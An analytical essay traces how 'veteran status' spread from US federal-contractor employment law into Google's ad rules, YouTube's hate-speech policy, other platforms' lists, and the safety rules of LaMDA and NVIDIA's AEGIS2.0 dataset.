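Executive Order 11246 covered companies that together employed more than 20 per cent of the US workforce, according to *Legislative Recommendations for Anti-discrimination and Equal Employment Opportunity Requirements in Federal Contracting* (2026), by the National Partnership for Women & Families, Equal Rights Advocates and The 75 Million Project. On 21 January 2025 President Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14173, "Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity". Three days later the Labor Department told its staff to stop all investigations and enforcement under the old order, according to a note added to the department's *Judges' Deskbook* (2021).

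The repeal of the regulations did not take effect until 26 October 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*. Title VII still bans discrimination based on race and sex, but the regulation that required contractors to say so in their job advertisements no longer exists.

Contractors' duties on disability, like those on veterans, rest on a statute, which gave the administration "less leeway", according to the employment lawyer Guy Brenner in Federal News Network's *Many of the disability compliance measures federal contractors rely on are going* (2026). A new disability rule still narrowed what contractors must do, and the form on which employees could report a disability ended on 21 September 2026, according to the Department of Labor's *Voluntary Self‐Identification of Disability Form*.

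The technical changes to the veterans' rules took effect on the same day. They removed references to Executive Order 11246, updated the contract thresholds and moved some enforcement procedures into the veterans' regulations. CalChamber's *OFCCP Publishes Final Rules Changing Federal Contractor Obligations* found no other significant changes, so contractors still have to print the line about protected veterans. The law firm Seyfarth advised its clients that they must also keep inviting veterans to identify themselves. The administration chose to cut back the disability rules but leave the veterans' rules nearly intact. The legal basis alone can't explain this difference, since disability rights also rest on a statute.

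Contractors are less likely than before to be audited. *Labor has mostly stopped checking whether federal contractors are following disability rules* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in October that a watchdog had found OFCCP had no plans to restart routine audits. The article was about disability, but OFCCP also enforces VEVRAA. A contractor that cut its job advertisements to what the regulations now require could mention protected veterans and leave out race. Few are likely to do so, because Title VII still applies to them and their advertisements already include the longer sentence.

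## How veteran status entered Google's advertising rules and YouTube's policy

Google's advertising rules named veterans as a protected group by May 2005, three years before YouTube's guidelines did. The advertising rule replaced a much broader one under which Google refused ads that criticised anybody.

### The ban on criticising anyone

AdWords let anyone buy a short text ad beside Google's search results. In January 2003 a religious website, Christian Courier, used it to promote an article on the ethics of human cloning, and Google suspended the ad. Jackson (2003) reproduced the emails in *The Google “Gag” Order*. In the first, Google said it did not accept websites containing "language that advocates against an individual, group, or organization". When Jackson asked what that meant, Google said it did not accept "anti-homosexual content". The cloning article linked to another article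 on the site, which attacked the gay movement. So Google's staff were already using the general ban to protect a particular group, although they had no published list of such groups.

The ban caused more trouble in 2004, an election year. Google removed ads in which the environmental group Oceana attacked Royal Caribbean, a cruise line that had paid $18 million in 1999 over illegal oil dumping. Google also rejected an ad headlined "Bush Lies", according to The Nation's *Google's 'Haphazard' Ad Policy*. The magazine had tried to place that ad itself, so it was not a neutral source.

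Another ad told Wal-Mart workers in Michigan that a union could help with job stability, safety, pay and benefits. Google ran it for three months and then rejected it under the same rule, although it didn't criticise anybody, according to UK Fundraising's *Google rejects trade union's Adwords advertisement* (2004). Google then agreed to look at it again.

In June 2004 Google dropped Jon Perr, a marketing consultant who wrote a political blog called Perrspectives, as an advertiser. Google objected to a blog passage that called the Bush White House "secretive, paranoid and vengeance-filled", and an employee suggested that he remove such references. It had no complaint about the text of his ads. Perr replied that the rule, if Google applied it evenly, would shut out virtually every newspaper and political party. In *Google's Gag Order* (Perrspectives, 2004), he pointed out that the New York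 Times still advertised on Google, although one of its columnists had just called John Ashcroft the worst attorney general in history. Google had also told one of Perr's readers that a site called "Michael Moore Hates America" was acceptable.

Advertisers could not have known the rule in advance. Google's published guidelines covered topics such as gambling and superlatives, but for criticism they only stated the company's right to "exercise editorial discretion". Search Engine Watch's *The Ads Google Just Says No To* called the unwritten rule the "anti-anti" policy and urged Google to publish its reasons for refusing ads.

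Google quietly relaxed the rule in mid-July 2004 and restored Perr's ads that month. ClickZ's *Google Ad Policies to Be Publicly Expanded* summed up the change as "Hate ads remain out, but protest ads are OK". That summer a Google spokesperson described two tests to The Nation. Google refused any ad whose text attacked someone, but it refused a website only if the site advocated against protected groups, which the spokesperson defined by race, gender and age, among other traits. Perr would have passed both tests, since his ads were mild and criticizing President Bush did not count as advocating against a protected group. The second test required Google to decide which groups to include on a protected list.

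Sheryl Sandberg, who ran Google's online sales, told ClickZ that the company was editing a page of public guidelines and that she would be disappointed if it took more than a few months.

### The nine protected groups

The new rule was public by the following spring, when Google got into another political row. On 28 April 2005 the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee ran an ad about the "many scandals" of Tom DeLay, the Republican majority leader in the House of Representatives. RightMarch.org, a conservative group, bought an identical ad naming the Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, instead. Google removed both ads, the Pelosi one first, and critics accused it of left-wing bias. According to MediaPost's *Search Experts*, a Google spokesman said an ad could call for a politician's ouster but couldn't portray the politician as corrupt.

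Perr wrote about the dispute on 7 May in Perrspectives' *Still Doing Evil* (2005) and quoted Google's new rule, which said that ads and their associated websites could not "promote violence or advocate against a protected group". Google defined protected groups by nine characteristics, in this order: race or ethnic origin, color, national origin, religion, disability, sex, age, veteran status, and sexual orientation/gender identity.

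Perr's blog is the only known source for the full list, and he had a grudge against Google, but he seems to have copied it accurately. He quoted the same nine items in the same order two years later, in Perrspectives' *Google Plays Politics with McCain* (2007). Both of his quotations also include a sentence that allows ads to campaign against candidates, parties and governments. Google used that sentence again, with only a comma's difference, in its January 2008 policy on political ads, which Technology Liberation Front's *Google's political advertising guidelines* (2008) reproduced.

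Under Google's *Our political advertising policies* (2008), political advertisers could not "advocate against a protected group." The policy didn't define the term and didn't need to, because it also required these advertisers to follow the rules for all AdWords ads.

Google's staff sometimes used a different phrase. In November 2007 Google refused to run an ad from activists that read "Help Impeach Cheney". Lopez's *Google Refuses to Run Impeachment Ad* quotes the email, in which Google said it did not accept websites that advocate against "a group protected by law". Christopher Langdon, who sued Google after it refused ads for his sites ncjusticefraud.com and chinaisevil.com, described the policy in the same terms, according to Internet Library's summary of his case.

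Lopez asked since when the law had protected the vice president from free speech. American law protects people from discrimination, mainly in employment, housing and services, but it doesn't protect the vice president, or racial or religious groups, from hostile websites. Whoever wrote Google's standard email was presumably thinking of the groups that discrimination law covers.

### How closely the list matches an equal-opportunity statement

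The nine items fit that reading, because federal or Californian employment law covered all of them. "Color" is the most telling, because it adds almost nothing to a rule against hatred that already covers race and ethnic origin, but American employers have listed it since the 1960s. The list doesn't include genetic information, which Congress first protected in 2008.

A drafter who worked from the government's best-known list of protected categories would have missed veterans. Search Engine Land's *A Google Ads setting allowed advertisers to exclude people of ‘unknown gender’* quotes a passage in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, names race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age, disability and genetic information. Veterans are absent because other agencies enforce the laws that protect them. Employers have to obey all these laws, so their equal-opportunity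 statements usually include veterans. The most likely source is therefore one of these statements, or a list based on one.

Google's list doesn't exactly match Title VII, which lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin in that order. Google put national origin third and sex sixth, and its phrase "race or ethnic origin" sounds more like European law than American. Google's early code of conduct puts veteran status near the start of its list, not near the end, so Google didn't simply copy that list into the advertising rule.

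The rule also leaves out marital status, which many employers include. Somebody may have cut the groups that don't attract hatred from a longer list, in which case they chose to keep veterans. The United States was then fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, so a drafter could easily have had soldiers in mind.

The recorded disputes over Google's ads before May 2005 concerned politicians, companies, celebrities and gay people. None concerned insults to veterans. The closest case involved Unknown News, a website that opposed the Iraq war. Perrspectives reported that Google restored the site's ads after a long correspondence in which the site established that its views were not against any person or group.

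No law required Google to mention veterans in a rule for advertisers. It is not known who drafted the list. Search Engine Watch reported, apparently in the spring of 2004, that Google had just hired someone from Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society to run its advertising policy. Anyone with that background would have known the usual American categories, but they were also familiar to people who had filled in job applications.

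### YouTube copies the list

YouTube opened in February 2005 as an independent company with its own rules. Its first terms of use banned material that was "hateful or racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable". In 2006 its Community Guidelines, a short public summary of what users may post, banned slurs and malicious stereotypes based on gender, sexual orientation, race, religion or nationality. Mchangama and colleagues traced these versions through archived web pages. Google agreed to buy YouTube in October 2006.

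By 11 June 2008 YouTube had rewritten the sentence, adding age, disability, gender identity and veteran status to the list and removing nationality. YouTube's guidelines as they appeared online on 4 December 2008 give the exact wording. The table compares it with the advertising rule and the YouTube guidelines in use in July 2017.

| Google's advertising rule, May 2005 | YouTube, December 2008 | YouTube, July 2017 |
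|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Race or ethnic origin | Race or ethnic origin |
| Color | | |
| National origin | | |
| Religion | Religion | Religion |
| Disability | Disability | Disability |
| Sex | Gender | Gender |
| Age | Age | Age |
| | | Nationality |
| Veteran status | Veteran status | Veteran status |
| Sexual orientation/gender identity | Sexual orientation/gender identity | Sexual orientation/gender identity |

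Removing "color" and "national origin" from the advertising rule's list and changing "sex" to "gender" produces YouTube's 2008 list, in the same order. Seven items can be arranged in 5,040 ways. Drafters don't choose an order at random, and nearly all of them start with race, but no convention puts disability before gender or veteran status between age and sexual orientation. Both lists also use the phrase "race or ethnic origin" and the slash in "sexual orientation/gender identity".

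YouTube also used the advertising rule's vocabulary. Later in 2008, it added tips to its guidelines that defined hate speech as content promoting hatred against "members of a protected group". Almost certainly, either somebody copied YouTube's list from the advertising rule or both came from the same document inside Google.

The loss of nationality also suggests that the drafter replaced YouTube's 2006 list with a ready-made one. Someone extending the old list would have kept its five traits and added four more, and it is hard to see why a site with viewers all over the world would decide to stop protecting people from hatred based on nationality. If the ready-made list didn't include nationality, the trait could have disappeared without anyone deciding to remove it.

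This is an inference, and its weak point is that the advertising rule included national origin. Somebody must have cut it, perhaps because it seemed to repeat "ethnic origin", just as "color" seems to repeat "race". YouTube could also have dropped nationality on purpose, for example to leave room for abuse between rival football fans. The drafter did look at YouTube's old text, because the word "gender" and the phrase about speech that attacks or demeans people both come from it.

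Nationality was still missing from the policy YouTube had online in January 2010, and it didn't return until 2014. For about six years, then, YouTube's written policy covered veteran status but not nationality. The words "race or ethnic origin" would have covered most attacks on Mexicans or Poles, but they were a poor fit for attacks on a nation with many ethnic groups.

YouTube doesn't seem to have explained any of this at the time. Its blog post announcing the tips, *Updated Community Guidelines*, mentions hate speech and incitement to violence but no newly protected groups.

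The 2014 change was an ordinary addition in which YouTube put nationality between age and veteran status and left the other seven items unchanged. Google's current advertising rule, *Inappropriate content*, also lists nationality there, so Google seems to have kept the two lists consistent.

### Later changes to YouTube's list

YouTube published a separate hate-speech policy in March 2014 and used it alongside the sentence in the Community Guidelines until 2020, when it deleted that sentence. The policy's list of protected categories changed most in 2019. Mchangama and colleagues count four additions that year: immigration status, sex, caste, and victims of major violent events.

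YouTube's own account differs slightly. When YouTube announced a stricter policy in June 2019, its *FAQs* presented only caste and victims as new, and listed immigration status and sex among eleven attributes the policy already covered. Both accounts can be right if YouTube added immigration status and sex earlier in 2019 without announcing it.

The FAQ also showed that YouTube added victims to its policy to remove videos claiming that events such as school shootings were staged. No comparable explanation is known for adding veterans.

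By 2019 the list was in roughly alphabetical order, which hid its resemblance to the advertising rule. Immigration status was out of order, between race and religion, and was still there in the thirteen-item version YouTube had online in September 2024.

In early 2025, YouTube merged caste, ethnicity and race into one line of the list, and sex, gender and sexual orientation into another, leaving nine lines in alphabetical order. It also removed the words "gender identity and expression". In *Advocates cry foul after YouTube quietly removes ‘gender identity’*, The Advocate used archived copies to date the change to between 29 January and 6 February. YouTube called it part of its regular copy edits and said its hate-speech policies had not changed. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, however, argued in its *2025 Social Media Safety Index* that the removal suggests YouTube no longer protects transgender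 and nonbinary people from hate.

Some evidence supports YouTube's account. Its June 2019 FAQ and its leaflet with figures from late 2020 both omitted the words "gender identity", even though the policy protected it at the time, according to Mchangama and colleagues. YouTube had evidently considered the shorter wording adequate before.

YouTube's 2025 edit left veteran status on its own line but merged six other entries into two, dropping only the name "gender identity". Tubefilter reported that YouTube also deleted an example of hate speech that described a protected group's status as "just a form of mental illness that needs to be cured". President Trump had signed an order on 20 January that recognised only two sexes and told federal agencies to remove references to gender identity. The timing makes a purely editorial motive hard to believe, but it doesn't prove that YouTube now enforces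 the policy differently.

### Which laws and which experts

YouTube's leaflet credits its definition of protected groups to "existing laws" and to consultation with experts. The experts probably had little to do with adding veterans. Google's *Featured policies*, a page about enforcement, describes them as specialists in violent extremism, supremacism, civil rights and free speech. It links their advice to the policy reviews that led to the June 2019 update. By then, veteran status had been on YouTube's list for eleven years. Experts may well have suggested caste or victims of violent events. If they also recommended veterans, they did so before 2008, and more likely before May 2005, when Google had only just begun to publish its advertising rules.

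The remaining possible source is the laws, and the statutes that put veterans beside race and religion are mostly about jobs. American hate-speech laws can't be the source, because the First Amendment doesn't allow a general ban on hate speech. YouTube's statement is therefore consistent with a list that came from employment law, but doesn't confirm it. The leaflet described a list that was more than a decade old, and whoever wrote it may not have known where each item came from.

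### What the policy forbids when the target is a veteran

YouTube's policy treats all protected groups alike, so rules written with race or religion in mind also apply to veterans. YouTube forbids claims that a group is mentally inferior, deficient or diseased. A video that told employers never to hire former soldiers because they are all mentally damaged would break that rule. A psychologist's lecture on the rate of post-traumatic stress disorder among veterans would not, because it describes an illness some veterans have without calling them inferior.

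The policy also bans stereotypes that incite or promote hatred. Calling every Vietnam veteran a baby killer would probably count. Accusing a particular platoon of killing civilians would not, because the accusation concerns what those men did and doesn't depend on their being veterans. The policy also doesn't cover criticism of a war, an army or a veterans' pension scheme, unless it turns into hatred of the people who served.

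American employment law protects both serving and retired soldiers, but this policy may cover only retired ones, because "veteran" normally means someone who has left the forces. A video that compares retired soldiers to vermin would break the policy, while the same video about serving soldiers might not.

The policy also doesn't distinguish between armies. If a Rohingya refugee posted a video calling former soldiers of Myanmar's army animals, the policy, read literally, would ban it, because it prohibits comparing a protected group to animals. A moderator might allow the video as condemnation of what the soldiers did or as documentary material. But a drafter who had considered veterans worldwide would probably have addressed former soldiers whom people hate for good reason.

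The 2019 rule against supremacist videos fits veterans even less well. Google describes it as a ban on using claims of one group's superiority to justify discrimination, segregation or exclusion, and lists veteran status as one of seven example traits. Videos calling for veterans to be segregated must be very rare. Most likely somebody shortened the full list without checking whether each item made sense in the new sentence.

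No published figure shows how often YouTube uses the policy to protect veterans. The company reports hate speech removals as a single total. It removed 18,950 videos under the policy in the last quarter of 2018 and 88,589 in the same quarter of 2019, according to Mchangama and colleagues. They note that the rise coincided with the stricter policy but don't claim the policy caused it. YouTube reported removing more than 97,000 videos and more than 46 million comments under the policy in the last quarter of 2020.

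Google also describes five videos that people flagged as hateful, none of which involved veterans. One used a child's face to imply that the child was gay, one called the Christchurch mosque shootings fake, and one was a song promoting violence against a racial group. The other two showed a dogfight and a medical organisation discussing Lyme disease. The published evidence does not show how many videos, if any, YouTube has removed for attacking veterans.

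## Which other products and platforms adopted it

Google also put the list into its rules for other products. An undated set of general rules for Google's services bans content that promotes hatred or violence towards groups. It names the same seven items as YouTube's 2008 guidelines, in the same order and with the same slash in "sexual orientation/gender identity". The rules for a website builder that Google offered to businesses do the same. Outside Google, the advertising company AppLovin and the blogging site Tumblr have used lists that closely resemble Google's. Facebook, Twitter and several other large platforms did not include veterans in theirs.

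### Google's other products

Google's AdSense programme pays website owners to show Google's ads. Until April 2017, its rule on hateful content listed the same seven items, according to cool.co's blog, which printed the old and new versions together. The rule was titled "Content that advocates against an individual, group, or organization". Google had used almost the same words in January 2003, when it suspended Christian Courier's ad about cloning.

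Google rewrote the rule on 26 April 2017, after some advertisers had withdrawn because their ads appeared next to extremist material. MarTech's *Google expands AdSense hate speech policy, launches page-level ad removal capabilities* reported that AdSense had more than two million publishers. Rick Summers, who ran Google's publisher policies, said his team had noticed people feeling freer to make personal attacks and express hateful thoughts online. Another executive, Philipp Schindler, had promised action on content that attacked people over "their race, religion, gender or similar categories". Neither man's reported remarks mention veterans.

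The old rule covered harassment, incitement to hatred and the promotion of violence. The new one also covers content that disparages people or promotes discrimination against them. It added nationality three years after YouTube did, so Google did not update all its lists together. It also added a catch-all for any other characteristic "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization".

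Google had named veterans about twelve years before it added that phrase, so the phrase can't be why they are on the list, even though it looks like the principle behind it. The word "other" implies that every trait already on the list is associated with systemic discrimination or marginalisation, which is debatable for veterans. Someone adding the phrase to an existing list wouldn't have had to ask whether veterans fit it, as someone drafting the list from that principle would. The phrase also opens the list to groups that Google hasn't named. For example, a website that disparages people over their caste can lose its ads, although the AdSense rule doesn't mention caste.

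Google now uses the newer wording widely. It appears in *Dangerous or derogatory content*, the rule for advertisers, and in *Abuse Program Policies & Enforcement*, which covers Docs and Drive. Google also uses it for Sites, its tool for building web pages. The wording was in the rules for users' posts on Search by April 2024, and it is still in *Community Guidelines for user generated content on Search*.

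Two Google products use longer versions of the list. *Hate speech*, which covers what people post on Maps, adds caste. *Developer Program Policy*, which covers apps on Google Play and took effect on 15 July 2026, adds caste and immigration status. Both policies put the added items just before the catch-all and keep veteran status between nationality and sexual orientation.

Google's *Hate Speech and Violent Behavior* rule for the Chrome Web Store, where people download browser extensions, mistakenly lists gender twice. Gender appears between disability and age, as in the older list, and again between sexual orientation and gender identity, as in the newer one. The rule also has "systematic" where the others have "systemic". Somebody probably joined the start of the old list to the end of the new one, and veteran status survived because both lists contained it. Anyone considering each group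 on its merits would surely have noticed the repetition.

Google's rule for autocomplete, which suggests searches as someone types, lists the categories in a different order. According to Search Engine Journal, the list runs from disability through gender, age and nationality to veteran status and sexual orientation. YouTube adopted the same order in 2014, so the autocomplete team may have copied YouTube or a document that both used.

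The AdSense rules also forbid website owners to target personalised ads using sensitive information. Google's examples include health, racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political affiliation, trade union membership and sexual orientation. They don't include veteran status, though they are not exhaustive. Most of the examples match the categories that European data protection law treats as sensitive. Another list on the same page names veterans but not political affiliation. The two lists most likely differ because the drafters worked from different bodies of law.

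### AppLovin's version

AppLovin's software places ads in mobile apps. Its rule for app publishers, *Prohibited Content*, bans hate speech that advocates violence or discrimination. The table compares its list of protected categories with three of Google's.

| Google's older list | AdSense since April 2017 | Chrome Web Store | AppLovin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Race or ethnic origin | Race or ethnic origin | Race or ethnic origin |
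| Religion | Religion | Religion | Religion |
| Disability | Disability | Disability | Disability/medical condition |
| Gender | | Gender | |
| Age | Age | Age | Age |
| | Nationality | | National origin |
| Veteran status | Veteran status | Veteran status | Veteran status |
| | | Nationality | |
| Sexual orientation/gender identity | Sexual orientation | Sexual orientation | Sexual orientation |
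| | Gender | Gender | Gender |
| | Gender identity | Gender identity | Gender identity |
| | | | Political association |
| | Catch-all: "systemic discrimination" | Catch-all: "systematic discrimination" | Catch-all: "systemic discrimination" |

AppLovin's list has the same order as the newer AdSense list and nearly the same catch-all. It differs in three places: it adds medical condition to disability, uses "national origin" where Google uses "nationality", and includes political association.

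AppLovin almost certainly copied Google's list, unless both copied a third text. Both companies put nine items in the same order before the same uncommon phrase. Knowledge of American discrimination law could explain why both list veterans, but it would hardly explain that match. AppLovin's page has no date, but Google's list is more likely the original because it developed in stages from 2005. AppLovin also had a practical reason to follow Google, since any app on Google Play has to obey Google's rules.

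The changes show that somebody at AppLovin read the list and was willing to alter it. That person decided to protect people from hatred over their politics and left veterans in. The wording doesn't show whether they agreed that veterans needed protection or just saw no reason to delete them.

AppLovin names veterans in its general ban on advocating discrimination, but not in its more detailed guidelines on harassment and discrimination further down the page. The list in those guidelines also omits political association, but it includes color, family status and genetic condition, which are typical of American discrimination law. Because the list only gives examples, it doesn't exclude veterans or political association.

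### The eight-platform study

Mchangama and colleagues, who dated YouTube's policy changes, did the same for seven other platforms. They collected each platform's terms of service and community guidelines from its founding until 1 April 2023, mostly from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a provision as a hate-speech policy if it used the word "hate" or "hatred" about speech or content, or if it banned things such as threats, attacks or slurs that target people because of their identity. They did not count general bans on offensive posts.

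For each year, the researchers recorded every characteristic that a platform's policies had covered for at least a month. Their dates can be off by up to a year because the archive may have saved a page long after the company changed it.

The average policy listed fewer than five characteristics before 2011, eight by 2017 and twelve by 2020. Across all the platforms and years, the policies listed 22 different characteristics. Political opinion was never among them, and only three of the eight platforms ever listed veteran status.

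| Platform | First year with three or more characteristics | Veteran status, up to April 2023 | Characteristics in early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 2006 | From 2008 | 14 |
| Facebook | 2011 | Never | 13 |
| Tumblr | 2012 | From 2012 | 11 |
| Instagram | 2015 | Never | 10 |
| TikTok (originally Musical.ly) | 2015 | Never | 14 |
| Snapchat | 2017 | From 2017 | 15 |
| Twitter | 2017 | Never | 11 |
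| Reddit | 2020 | Never | 12 |

Veteran status therefore contributed little to the growth in the average. Platforms mostly added other characteristics, such as gender identity, caste and immigration status. Mchangama and colleagues suggest that the growth may partly reflect what the law professor Eugene Volokh calls "censorship envy", in which groups demand the protection that others already have. That may explain some of the later additions, but it is a weaker explanation for veterans, who were on YouTube's list before most of the growth.

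The researchers also write that restricting speech to protect veterans, as Tumblr and Snapchat did, is arguably incompatible with Article 19 of the ICCPR, which allows limits on expression only where they are necessary. They take the same view of age on Tumblr's list and of pregnancy and weight on Snapchat's, so they object more to long lists in general than to the inclusion of veterans.

### Where Tumblr and Snapchat probably got it

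Tumblr probably started from one of Google's lists. It introduced its own list in March 2012, under the heading "Malicious Bigotry". The eight characteristics were the nine that the study counts for YouTube at the time, minus gender identity. That match could be a coincidence, since most of the eight are common, but the order is better evidence. Tumblr's 2018 version still has age, veteran status and sexual orientation one after another, as YouTube's list did in 2008. Without the items Tumblr had added by then, only disability is in a different place.

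Snapchat's list more likely came from an equal-opportunity statement than from a Google policy. The 2017 wording that Mchangama and colleagues reproduce has eight characteristics, omits age, and puts sexual orientation before gender and disability. It ends with "disability, or veteran status", and Campbell Scientific's contract paragraph, which many federal contractors share, ends its list with nearly the same words. However, a few common words at the end of a list are much weaker evidence than AppLovin's nine items in a row.

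If that is right, veteran status moved from employment documents into hate-speech rules at least twice, once at Google and once at Snapchat. The companies' shared legal background could produce similar lists even if neither copied the other.

In 2021 Snapchat added seven characteristics, including age, weight and socio-economic status. Of everything on the eight platforms' lists, socio-economic status is the closest to property, a ground listed in treaties. Snapchat put five of the seven after veteran status but didn't move the "or", so readers can still see where the old list ended.

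### American platforms that left veterans out

Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit are American and subject to the same federal employment laws as Google, but none of them had listed veterans by April 2023. Being American is evidently not enough for a company to list veterans. Whoever drafts the list also has to work from a source that names them or think of them independently.

Mchangama and colleagues record that Facebook's 2011 list covered race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, gender, sexual orientation, disability and disease. It left out veterans and age, which are standard in American equal-opportunity statements, and included disease, which is not. Facebook therefore doesn't seem to have started from an employer's list.

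In 2020 Facebook began protecting age and then occupation, but only in attacks that also mention another protected characteristic. An attack on Muslim nurses could break the rule because of their occupation as well as their religion, while the same attack on nurses in general would not count as hate speech. Soldiering is also an occupation, so Facebook had considered something close to veteran status and decided not to protect it by itself.

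Instagram, which belongs to the same company, published a list in 2015 that was almost identical to Facebook's. Twitter did not explicitly ban hate speech until 2017. The list it then adopted, as quoted by Mchangama and colleagues, shares nine of its ten characteristics with Instagram's. Both lists say "religious affiliation" where Google says "religion", and both include disease. The researchers suggest that Twitter and Reddit may have used other platforms' policies as a blueprint when they banned hate speech. If Twitter did, it probably used Facebook's or Instagram's list, neither of which included veterans.

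Reddit is harder to explain this way. It introduced its rule on 29 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd and after more than 600 of its communities had signed an open letter demanding a ban on hate speech. Its list seems to be based on American employment law, since it opens with race, color, religion and national origin and includes pregnancy. But Title VII doesn't cover veteran status, so a drafter who relied on it alone would have left veterans out.

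Reddit also protects "victims of a major violent event and their families". YouTube had added "victims of a major violent event and their kin" a year earlier. The phrase is unusual enough to suggest that Reddit's drafter consulted YouTube's list. If so, the drafter saw "veteran status" and left it out.

Reddit may have left out veterans because it didn't consider them vulnerable. Its rule bans hate based on "identity or vulnerability", and at first it excluded "groups of people who are in the majority" from protection. Reddit removed those words within days, after users pointed out that women can be a majority, but they show that it was considering which groups are vulnerable. Reddit also left out age and caste, both of which were on YouTube's list, so it may have dropped veterans just to shorten the list.

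## How it reached rules and safety data for AI models

Veteran status reached AI models by at least two routes. In 2022 Google's researchers reused YouTube's list in the safety rules for LaMDA, a family of language models for conversation. The chipmaker NVIDIA later included veteran status in a dataset for training content filters, using a list that seems to come from a staff harassment policy. Most AI developers' usage policies have shorter lists or none.

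### LaMDA's thirteen characteristics

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) sets out three safety rules for the model's responses. The first covers risks of harm, such as dangerous instructions and medical advice. The second is to avoid unjust impacts on people, and it gives thirteen "sensitive characteristics" as examples. The third covers misinformation and taking sides in party politics. The table puts the thirteen characteristics beside YouTube's list as it stood in September 2024.

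| | YouTube's hate-speech policy | LaMDA's second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | Age |
| 2 | Caste | Caste |
| 3 | Disability | Disability |
| 4 | Ethnicity | Ethnicity |
| 5 | Gender identity and expression | Gender identity and expression |
| 6 | Nationality | Nationality |
| 7 | Race | Race |
| 8 | Immigration status | Immigration status |
| 9 | Religion | Religion |
| 10 | Sex/gender | Sex/gender |
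| 11 | Sexual orientation | Sexual orientation |
| 12 | Victims of a major violent event and their kin | Victims of a major violent event |
| 13 | Veteran status | Veteran status |

The only difference is that LaMDA's rule leaves out the victims' kin. Both lists are alphabetical except that they put immigration status between race and religion, and victims before veterans. Two people alphabetising their lists separately would be unlikely to make the same two mistakes.

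This copy of YouTube's list is later than the LaMDA paper, but Google's *Transparency Report* gives the same items in the same order, and YouTube had added caste and victims in 2019. The resemblance to LaMDA's rule is hard to see on YouTube's current page because YouTube has regrouped the list into nine lines.

The examples under LaMDA's second rule also follow YouTube's policy. They forbid comparing people to animals, calling a group inferior, deficient or diseased, and using claims of superiority to justify segregation or exclusion. A study of eight platforms by Mchangama and colleagues (The Future of Free Speech, 2023) reports that YouTube also banned conspiracy theories and the denial of well-documented violent events. LaMDA's third rule bans both. The drafters also kept the phrase "a protected group", which YouTube defines, without defining it in LaMDA's rules.

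The appendix that contains the rules doesn't mention YouTube. It credits the rules to a research team with varied cultural and professional backgrounds, who spent time working out what safety should mean for a chatbot. That may well be true, but the team could have debated subjects such as medical advice at length and still taken its list of characteristics from another part of the company.

### From hatred to "unjust impacts"

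YouTube's list names the people whom its users may not attack. LaMDA's rule has a wider purpose because Thoppilan and colleagues derived their safety objectives from Google's AI Principles, which the company first published in 2018. In them, Google promised to avoid "unjust impacts on people, particularly those related to sensitive characteristics". Its examples were race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, and political or religious belief.

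LaMDA's second rule opens with the same words. It then describes the characteristics as "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization", the phrase that ends Google's list for website owners who carry its ads, and follows this with YouTube's list. The drafters therefore seem to have joined three Google texts into one sentence. In doing so, they replaced a list with one that added veterans and dropped income and political belief.

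The paper gives no reason for the exchange, but the most likely one is convenience. The researchers needed rules that paid raters could apply to thousands of chatbot replies. YouTube's policy included worked examples of violations, while the AI Principles contained only a general promise.

The new opening of LaMDA's rule introduces the characteristics with "such as", so the rule can cover groups it doesn't name. It can also cover replies that contain no hatred. For example, a shopkeeper might ask a chatbot how to choose between two applicants, and it might politely suggest passing over the former soldier on the grounds that veterans find it hard to settle. A YouTube moderator might not regard that as hate speech, but it is clearly an unjust impact. The wider wording gave veteran status a role similar to its original one in employment law.

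Nearly all the examples under the rule still describe hatred or contempt, so raters who relied on them would have looked mainly for insults.

### How the rules shaped LaMDA's answers

Google first needed examples of good and bad replies. Employees, volunteers and paid crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, totaling 48,000 turns. In some they chatted normally, in others they raised sensitive topics, and in the rest they tried to provoke the model into breaking the rules.

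Three other crowdworkers, all from a pool in the United States, then checked each reply against the safety objectives. A reply passed only if, for every objective, at least two of the three found no violation. Google trained LaMDA to predict these ratings so the model could score its own drafts.

When somebody wrote to the finished LaMDA model, it generated several replies and discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by quality, giving three times as much weight to whether a reply made sense as to whether it was specific or interesting. Google also scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training data the same way, kept the 800,000 that did well on safety and quality, and trained LaMDA on those.

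The list could therefore affect LaMDA's answers in two ways. If raters had marked down replies that called veterans damaged, LaMDA would have learned to reject similar drafts. Its later training data would also have contained fewer such remarks, making it less likely to write them.

It is unknown whether this ever happened. Thoppilan and colleagues found that the training made LaMDA considerably safer, and that making the model larger without the training did not help much. But they scored safety overall, not for each characteristic. Google also told participants that it would not release the conversations, so outsiders can't check how many mentioned veterans.

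### NVIDIA's harassment category

Three years later, veteran status appeared in an AI safety taxonomy that shows no obvious influence from YouTube. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presented a dataset of 34,248 prompts and exchanges with chatbots, which people and AI models labelled as safe or as belonging to a category of harm. NVIDIA built it to train guard models, which check what users ask and what a chatbot answers. The taxonomy has twelve core categories, such as violence and threats, and nine narrower ones, such as malware.

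Veteran status is listed under "Harassment" rather than "Hate". The description of harassment forbids singling people out over protected characteristics and lists eighteen, several of which make sense only in an American workplace.

| Entry in the harassment list | Probable source |
|---|---|
| "Age (40+)" | Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 |
| Disability, "including being regarded as disabled" | Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 |
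| Pregnancy, "childbirth or related medical conditions" | Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1978 |
| Genetic information | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 |
| "Military or veteran status" | USERRA; California's Fair Employment and Housing Act |
| Citizenship status | Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 |
| "Political activity, or affiliation" | California Labor Code |
| Taking or requesting "statutorily protected leave" | Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993; state laws |

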